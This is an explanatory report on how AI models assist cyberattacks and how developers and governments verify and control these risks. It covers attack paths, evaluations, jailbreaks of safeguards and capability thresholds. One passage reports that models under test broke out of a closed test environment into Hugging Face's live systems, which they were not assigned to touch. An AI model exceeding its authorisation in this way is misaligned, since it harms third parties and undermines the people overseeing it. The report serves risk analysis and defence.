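# Controls for verified attack paths in AI-assisted cyber operations and how they are chosen

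## What is a verified attack path, and who can act on one?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from unauthorized access. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write program code, so they can help both defenders and attackers. Developers and governments test how much the models help. During 2026 the results grew serious enough that OpenAI delayed parts of one model's development and release, and a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Each time, someone had to decide what the evidence justified. That depends on exactly what a test or incident has shown, which is hard to state without first describing how an attack runs from beginning to end.

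### An invented attack

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's starting position to the intended harm. Suppose a thief wants the customer records of Harrow Dental Supplies, a fictional company that sells equipment to clinics and keeps the records on a server inside its office network. She starts with reconnaissance, using public sources to learn what software the company runs and who works there. She gets in through a flaw in the web shop, which nobody has updated for a year. The account she gains access to can do almost nothing, so she has to gain privileges, turning it into something like an administrator's account. From the web shop's machine, she moves through the network to the server that holds the records and copies them out.

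Each step depends on the one before it. If Harrow keeps its shop up to date, she needs another way in. If the shop's machine has no connection to the records server, an administrator's account on it is of little use to her. Defenders have reasoned this way for years. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain divides an attack into seven stages, and the MITRE ATT&CK framework catalogues the techniques that real attackers use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, calls the same idea a "kill chain".

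This report uses "verified attack path", which is not a standard term among security specialists, as a working term for an attack path that a reproducible test or an investigated incident has shown an AI system can complete or materially help with. A high score on an isolated puzzle does not meet that definition by itself. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that does well at reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions without its source code. The score is evidence of a skill, but a defender cannot tell from it whether to buy new tools, rewrite the emergency plan or do nothing.

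The word "materially" in the definition is imprecise. Most developers' own rules use a similar word, such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such words have no agreed meaning, so each company judges for itself. Verification also doesn't establish that anyone will attempt the attack. Attackers may ignore a real path, for instance because an easier one leads to the same records.

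### Where an AI system changes the path

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that AI mostly changes how much time, labour and expertise each stage of an attack takes, and how hard the attack is to repeat at scale. They look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually get stuck and defenders have their best chance of stopping them. Help from AI at a bottleneck matters much more than help at a stage that was already easy. To keep the exercise realistic, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven typical attack chains.

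The classic bottleneck for an attacker is finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. This can take specialists months. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not permit. Harrow's thief needed no zero-day, because the company had left a known flaw unfixed. If a model made zero-days easy to find, keeping the shop up to date would no longer be enough to keep her out, and the company would depend more on the defenses behind the shop.

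The evidence for AI assistance is uneven across her five steps. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found it strongest for discovering flaws and writing malicious code, which matter mainly for entry and for gaining privileges. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Models did worse in long operations, where they lost track of where they were, issued irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors. Moving through an unfamiliar network is a long operation of this kind. However, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

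That survey, published in February 2026, is already partly out of date. It recorded no fully autonomous attack from start to finish outside the laboratory, but by July OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes expert-led tests in which the company's Astra model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. The model was able to run commands on the host machine through the browser, and to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system. These are the developer's own results, but they cover the entry and privilege steps of a path like the one into Harrow, against much harder targets.

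The measure that matters for a decision is uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the AI system beyond what other available tools already allow. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which would let a thief who could never have entered Harrow do so, from throughput uplift, which would let a gang that could always have robbed Harrow rob three hundred similar firms in the same week. Most of what Bengio and colleagues found in real attacks was throughput uplift, with familiar methods used faster and on a larger scale, though they warn that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. If a freely available model finds the same flaw just as easily, restricting the AI system protects Harrow very little.

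### One finding, two uses

Cyber capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves attack and defence. This is truer of cybersecurity than of most dangerous fields, because attackers and defenders often make the same discovery, that a line of code contains a mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's GPT‑5.6‑Cyber model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have chained together. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and told Google, which issued a fix.

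The numbers have grown since. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers in November 2026, it claimed the model had found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. It also claimed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were new, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A maintainer can use each exploit to confirm that the flaw is real, but someone else could use the same exploit to attack Linux systems.

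Attackers and defenders are in similar positions only until a flaw is discovered. An attacker then needs just one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that gives selected organisations a powerful model to search their software, reports that more than ten thousand serious flaws were found in about a month, and that progress is now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers by May 22, 2026, and the maintainers had confirmed patches for 97 of them, or about 6%.

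That count came early, and some fixes take months, so the final repair rate may be higher than 6%. Outsiders also cannot examine the data behind it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls the shortage of patches weird, objects that Anthropic will not release the details, and denies that its model finds flaws better than other models do. His doubts bear more on how much uplift the model gives than on the point about repair, because attackers have time to exploit unfixed flaws whenever any model finds them faster than people can fix them.

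### A malicious user, or a model outside its authorisation

OpenAI names two ways Astra could lead to severe harm. The first is through a malicious person who uses the model, like Harrow's thief. That person will face safeguards, which are controls built into or around the AI system, and may try a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A narrow jailbreak works only in specific circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed scale for describing how severe a given jailbreak is.

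On the second route, nobody needs to be malicious. A capable model, given a legitimate task, takes actions that no one authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, an exercise in turning known flaws into exploits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, the models found flaws, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was not part of the assignment. The incident closely fits the working definition of a verified attack path because it was investigated and the models went from a closed test environment to a third party's live systems.

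The two routes call for different precautions. Checking customers' identities does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions in the developer's own laboratory. Refusal training is also less effective there, because testers deliberately weaken a model's refusals to measure the most it can do, as OpenAI had done in July. OpenAI says, based on its own retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the models under test did not have those safeguards.

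The routes sometimes overlap. A hospital's security team may pass every identity check, receive a model with fewer restrictions, and use it to probe the hospital's network. The team's honest intentions will not protect a supplier if the model also gets into the supplier's systems. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry both risks. It advises such customers to run security work in isolated environments, review the model's actions before they take effect, and specify which systems the model may access.

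### The controls, and who holds them

A control is any measure that makes a path harder to use, easier to detect or less harmful. Developers and governments have repeatedly used six kinds so far.

| Control | What it does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Limits a capability to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Trusted access is a programme that gives such users capabilities withheld from the public. | Developer; cloud host; government, by legal order |
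| Refusal and blocking | Training makes the model decline harmful requests. Classifiers, automated systems that label requests, outputs or a model's internal activity as permitted or not, can stop what the model would have answered. | Developer; cloud host, with filters of its own |
| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, or for unauthorised actions by the model itself. | Developer; cloud host; target organisation, on its own network |
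| Staged release | Opens a model to successively larger groups, with a check before each step. | Developer; government, by request or order |
| Pausing | Halts training, testing or public access while people investigate or strengthen protections. | Developer; cloud host, for the access it provides; government, by order, where the law allows |
| Repair | Removes the flaw on which the path depends. | Software maintainer, who writes the fix; target organisation, which installs it; developer, who can report flaws and propose patches |

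The developer appears in every row, and early on it may be the only party that can act. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held one large training run until August 28. No cloud host, maintainer or target could have done that, and outsiders may not know that a model in training exists.

A cloud host runs the model on its own machines for its own customers, so it can close an account that the developer may never see. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Fable 5 reaches users through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that rewrites itself by contacting an AI service as it runs, and that stops working properly once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

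Governments can impose wider restrictions, but these tend to be less targeted. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the cause to be a narrow jailbreak. The statement objects on grounds of uplift, arguing that publicly available models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the Amazon researchers behind the finding had also obtained an exploit in one case. Anthropic maintained that this revealed no ability unique to its strongest model.

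A government can bring about a staged release without running any part of it. Two weeks after the order, Anthropic said the government would let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The remaining restrictions ended on June 30. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners at first.

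Maintainers and target organisations have no say over the model, but they control the software and systems being attacked. If the maintainer of Harrow's shop software fixes the flaw and Harrow installs the fix, no attacker can get in that way, with or without AI. Harrow can also separate its records from its shop and watch for large transfers of data at odd hours, and neither step requires knowing which model the thief used.

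That independence matters most with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see their requests or suspend their account. A staged release helps only before publication. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays TechCrunch's reports of some security researchers already complaining that limits on the defenders' tier of OpenAI's programme put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How much weight this deserves depends on how closely those models match the restricted ones on the path in question. Where they come close, most of the protection has to come from repair and the target's own defences.

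## How is an attack path verified, and how much does each test show?

Only testing can show whether a freely available model comes close to a restricted one on a given attack path. Testers choose a starting position, a target and a condition that counts as success. They let the model try, then use evidence other than the model's own account to check whether it met the condition. They also repeat the attempt, since a single success may be luck.

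Tests differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include. As a rough guide, the table lists the evidence from least to most realistic. A recorded attack proves that somebody was willing to try, which no laboratory test can, but a controlled trial is much better for measuring uplift.

| Evidence | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model can state facts about attacks | Whether it can carry out any step |
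| Capture-the-flag tasks | It has particular skills, on targets built for the purpose | Whether it can link steps or break real software |
| Exploit development on known flaws | It can turn a public flaw into a working exploit | Whether it could have found the flaw; whether targets have already fixed it |
| Cyber ranges | It can link many steps across a simulated network | Active defenders; real targets |
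| Expert-led tests on hardened real software | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected products | The rest of the path; uplift over other tools |
| Controlled trials of human uplift | People do better with the model than without it | Whether real attackers resemble the participants; damage |
| Misuse seen in real attacks | Attackers use the model, sometimes on live targets | What they could have done without it; attacks nobody noticed |

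### Questions, puzzles and known flaws

Knowledge questions take little effort to run, and a computer can mark them. But a model that can explain how intruders gain an administrator's rights may still fail to gain them on the web shop's machine at Harrow Dental Supplies, the fictional company from the opening example. The model's first command might produce an error that no textbook covers. Anyone can also find much of the knowledge with a web search, so a high score is poor evidence of uplift.

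In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a target system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, grades its tasks by difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, these tasks always have a solution, while someone probing Harrow's web shop has no guarantee of finding a way in.

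AISI also converts results on tasks like these into a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% success. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the tasks could barely measure them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so testers cannot tell how much longer a task it could complete. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps models comparable but understates what they could do with more tokens.

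Exploit-development tests use flaws in real software. The tester gives the model a publicly known flaw, and the model has to write a working exploit for it. The model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Harrow's thief could also skip that step because Harrow was slow to patch, and many real organisations are just as slow. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* cites Microsoft data showing that Linux servers can take more than ten weeks to patch, and that network appliances can stay unpatched for more than a year.

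OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. But people discuss public flaws and publish the fixes, so a model may have read the answers during training, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 more recent high-severity flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. On this test, Astra got its own code to run much more often than the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days, which it is very unlikely to have memorised from a published account, and used them in an exploit chain.

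The replacement set makes it less likely that contamination explains Astra's results, though 20 flaws in one engine are a narrow sample. OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself. It also gave Astra the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access tier, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, provides some outside evidence for the same conclusion. Its FrontierCyber tests use real systems and are grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model can get a perfect score on one benchmark and 38% on another because each score depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. Neither score is the chance that an attack on a real company would work.

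Low scores can also mislead. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every one. Astra's refusals don't show that it lacks the ability to complete the tasks, and somebody who found a jailbreak might get a very different result.

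### A simulated network from beginning to end

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people can test attacks safely. AISI built one called The Last Ones, modelled on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range corresponds to the thief's path after she gets in through Harrow's web shop.

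Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average is useful because a model that reliably completes 22 steps may help a human attacker who can take over when it stalls. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

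The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it, but AISI had warned that this failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and results were still improving at that limit.

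The main weakness of these ranges is that nobody defends them. They have no security staff and little of the defensive software that companies often run, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. How well the result applies therefore depends on the target. Harrow, if it has no security team and keeps no proper logs, resembles The Last Ones more closely than a bank does. At the bank, a clumsy command at step four might end the attack. AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which should help show whether a model that can complete a path can also do so unnoticed.

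### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts give an observed success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. This interval comes from the standard exact method, which assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur that rarely.

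The interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 of 10. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, but the evidence for that comes partly from Cooling Tower.

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 30% and five attempts, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The two ends of the interval give 29% and more than 99%, so the ten runs don't show whether an attacker who tries five times would usually fail or almost always succeed at least once.

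Real attempts are often not independent. A model that fails because it misunderstands one particular machine may fail in the same place every time. If somebody at Harrow notices the first intrusion and closes the way in, the second attempt is harder. An attacker can avoid this by moving on to another company. The gang from the earlier discussion of throughput uplift has three hundred similar firms to rob. If all of them are as poorly defended as the range and the gang already has access to each, one attempt per firm would produce about 20 successful intrusions, even at a 7% success rate.

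An attack path may still be open after ten failed attempts. With no successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0 to about 31%. A path that works one time in ten would produce ten straight failures about 35% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, testers would need nearly 370 failures in a row, and the result would still apply only to the model, tools and budget they had used. For example, Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved because AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model.

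Small rates also matter when testing whether a model exceeds its authorisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber left a service outside its assignment alone 99.93% of the time without safety instructions, and every time with them. At the 99.93% rate, there would be about an even chance of at least one violation in a thousand comparable tasks.

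### Unknown flaws in real software

In expert-led tests, specialists have a model look for previously unknown flaws in real products with strong protections. Astra's browser and operating-system exploits, described earlier, came from such tests and were a large part of why OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating. They are strong evidence for particular steps of an attack path. The browser attack worked when the browser opened a file, so an attacker would still have to get someone at Harrow to open that file, then reach the records server and take the data out. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so readers can't use it to calculate an interval like the ones above.

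OpenAI arranged tests with the security company Dragos that combined a simulated setting with real software. In Help Net Security's report on OpenAI's release, Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, says his company placed a model on a mock power-plant network and told it almost nothing. He says the model identified the industrial equipment and found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. Finding real flaws in real software is good evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities, but a test on a mock plant cannot show how operators would react or how much damage an attack would cause.

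The largest published exercise of this kind is OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root* presents it as a single automated run that found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. For Harrow's thief, this is the privilege step. She would still need to get in first, and the kernel flaws alone would not let her reach another machine.

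Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages:

- AI agents chose the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code.
- Other agents searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
- A further group tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%.
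- Exploit-writing agents took the most promising flaws and produced 1,169 exploits that gave full control of a machine with a regular distribution's standard protections switched on.
- After OpenAI grouped exploits that relied on the same flaw, 948 distinct flaws remained.

Each stage removed or merged claims that an earlier stage would have let through, and the last figure is less than half the first. What "thousands of vulnerabilities" means in a headline therefore depends on which stage the count comes from.

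A working exploit can also use the wrong flaw. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained full control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 attacks are still evidence of what the model can do, but they would have been useless for repair, because fixing the assigned flaw would have left the real route open. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

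The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. The newer model exploited more than five times as many flaws as GPT‑5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 in the same testing system. That suggests a large gain in throughput between the two OpenAI models, but it does not measure uplift over the free tools that an attacker would use if OpenAI withheld both. The evidence for new kinds of attack is weaker. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted 10 techniques that they had not seen before, and outside kernel specialists said they had not seen them either.

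### What the maintainers confirmed

Almost all of these figures come from OpenAI. The software's maintainers are best placed to check them, but their confirmation covers only part of the headline numbers.

For Linux, OpenAI counted 61 of the 948 flaws as patched in the main kernel by the end of its ten-day scan and review. Another 43 had patches in staging, and 299 more were being reported and publicly discussed. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* treats the 61 as evidence that not all of the findings were new, which fits OpenAI's statement that 588 were previously unknown. A patch shows that maintainers agreed there was something to fix, but not that they ran OpenAI's exploit or accepted its severity rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed 304 findings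 it calls critical, with proposed patches attached.

ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes the November 8 kernel update by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Commenting on AI-assisted repairs in general, he wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". His comment is encouraging about repair but doesn't confirm the 948.

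The 81 Firefox findings have better support. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said in a statement that GPT-6 Cyber had found previously unknown high-severity flaws and helped Mozilla ship fixes. This confirms the kind of flaws the model found, but not how many. In an earlier collaboration with Mozilla, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Grinstead also said that Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of advanced models, which makes GPT-6 Cyber's findings more impressive than a raw comparison would suggest.

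There is good reason to wait for maintainers to review findings. On November 6, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, said he had received 45 reports through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. One project's results may not be typical, but these are far below the 94.2% true-positive rate that Anthropic claims overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* also reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger. Both sets of figures concern Anthropic's findings, so we cannot infer from them how many of OpenAI's would fail the same scrutiny.

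Careful checking sharply reduces the number of AI findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft began with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A confirmed flaw becomes a verified attack path only when someone shows that an attacker can reach it and gain something by using it.

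### Comparing people with and without the model

None of the results so far measures uplift for a human attacker. AISI and OpenAI mostly compare one model with another. A controlled trial would randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same target, and let only one group use the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a strong model may already be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

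Suppose researchers give 40 volunteers a copy of Harrow's network. Nine of the 20 with the model reach the customer records, compared with four of the 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size, 25 percentage points, about 18% of the time. A convincing trial would need more people or a finer measure than success and failure, such as the number of steps completed or the hours taken. Measuring hours would also detect throughput uplift, which a count of successes would miss if both groups eventually got in.

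The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If its members have only a search engine, the trial estimates the uplift from having the model at all. A developer deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how much better it is than the best alternative attackers could use, so the comparison group should have that alternative. The two estimates can differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If that held for a particular attack path, a trial that gave GPT-5.5 to the comparison group would find little uplift from Mythos Preview.

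A trial of this kind still provides little evidence of how often real attacks would occur or how much damage they would do. Volunteers on a simulated network do not risk prison, and they have only an afternoon, while criminals may have months.

### Misuse seen in real attacks

Records of real attacks fill some of the gaps left by trials. They show that attackers ignore most flaws. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks, around 0.5%. Flaws that let an ordinary user gain control of a machine, like those OpenAI found in Linux, make up 11% of all disclosed flaws but 18% of the exploited ones, which means that attackers have used a little under 1% of them. If that rate held for OpenAI's 948 exploits, attackers would use about eight. The true number could be much higher, because the rate comes from a period when exploits usually took skilled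 people a long time to write, and because it leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Even so, the rate is a reason not to assume that every exploit will be used in an attack.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied how attackers use AI by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics.

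Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts were used to develop capabilities, mainly malicious software, and 84% to seek help with avoiding defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) were used for lateral movement, the step in which Harrow's thief goes from the web shop's machine to the records server. This fits the weakness in long operations that earlier tests had found, though attackers may also have had other tools for that stage or hidden it from Anthropic. In the second half of the year, use shifted somewhat towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered.

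Anthropic also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and the way the user accesses it could enable the harm, and up to 30 on actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

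The analysis found that an attacker's technical skill and number of techniques are weak guides to risk, although security teams often look at both. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding tool also made little difference. Lateral movement was the best single marker, and the 54 accounts that attempted it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Even that marker would have missed what was unusual about GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the attacker behind the largely automated intrusion of November 2025. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, a number comparable to many medium-risk accounts, but the attacker had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one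 stage after another with little human direction.

These findings need some caution because Anthropic devised the score itself. The researchers removed skill from the total before testing how well skill predicted it. But the scoring gives heavy weight to the techniques they found most typical of dangerous users, such as lateral movement, so it may produce part of that link. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, which probably leaves out some of the most careful attackers. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the 832 account holders would have achieved without Claude.

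## What do developers' rules require at each level of evidence?

Most large AI developers decided how they would respond to results like these before the results existed. They published safety policies, usually built around capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger controls. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Writing the rules early is attractive because it is hard to judge a danger fairly when a finished model is ready to launch.

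### From a defined ability to a required control

OpenAI judged Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines two levels of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

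OpenAI's staff test each model during development and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to secure the model during development, protect it against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, even if they are not yet in place. Another part of the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans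 to release the model.

These rules concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines here as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The theft of Harrow's customer records would fall far below both sets of thresholds.

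Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes considerable judgement. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on one evaluation, since a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. It recommends several kinds of evidence, including whether the model does significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as finding zero-days, writing complex malware and attacking hardened targets. However, the Forum acknowledges that which combination of evidence is enough is still unclear.

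The Forum found that capability had become the most common trigger for cyber risk. It is a middle option between the computing power used to train a model and an estimate of the risk. Computing power is a simpler trigger because it is easy to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. A risk estimate would be the most direct trigger, but nobody can make one reliably.

### Five developers' thresholds

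The table shortens five developers' cyber thresholds from wording the Forum compiled in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy that February, while OpenAI restated its Critical level in nearly the same words in September. The last four rows therefore show those companies' January rules, which may no longer be current.

| Developer | Ability or outcome that counts | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
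| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: exploits zero-days of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. | High: January 2026. Critical: September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. | January 2026, before the February revision |
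| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. | January 2026 |
| Meta | Breaks into a company-sized network with best-practice protection, automatically and from end to end; or finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them; or causes widespread economic damage through fraud at scale. | January 2026 |
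| Microsoft | High: gives people of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: does so for low-skilled people exploiting major flaws, or enables well-resourced experts to use novel strategies against hardened targets. | January 2026 |

These definitions require different evidence. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, so expert-led tests on well-protected software can in principle show whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to uplift, which those tests do not measure. Google DeepMind's definition also requires an estimate of how much extra harm attackers would cause. The same test results might therefore be enough for OpenAI to conclude that a model had crossed its threshold, but not enough for Google DeepMind to decide.

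Developers also differ in what they compare a model with. When OpenAI decides whether a danger is new enough to track, it compares the model with older tools, such as those available in 2021, so a rival's equally capable model does not make the danger less new. According to the Forum's January list, Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, when it objected to the US order against Fable 5 by arguing that public models could find the same flaws.

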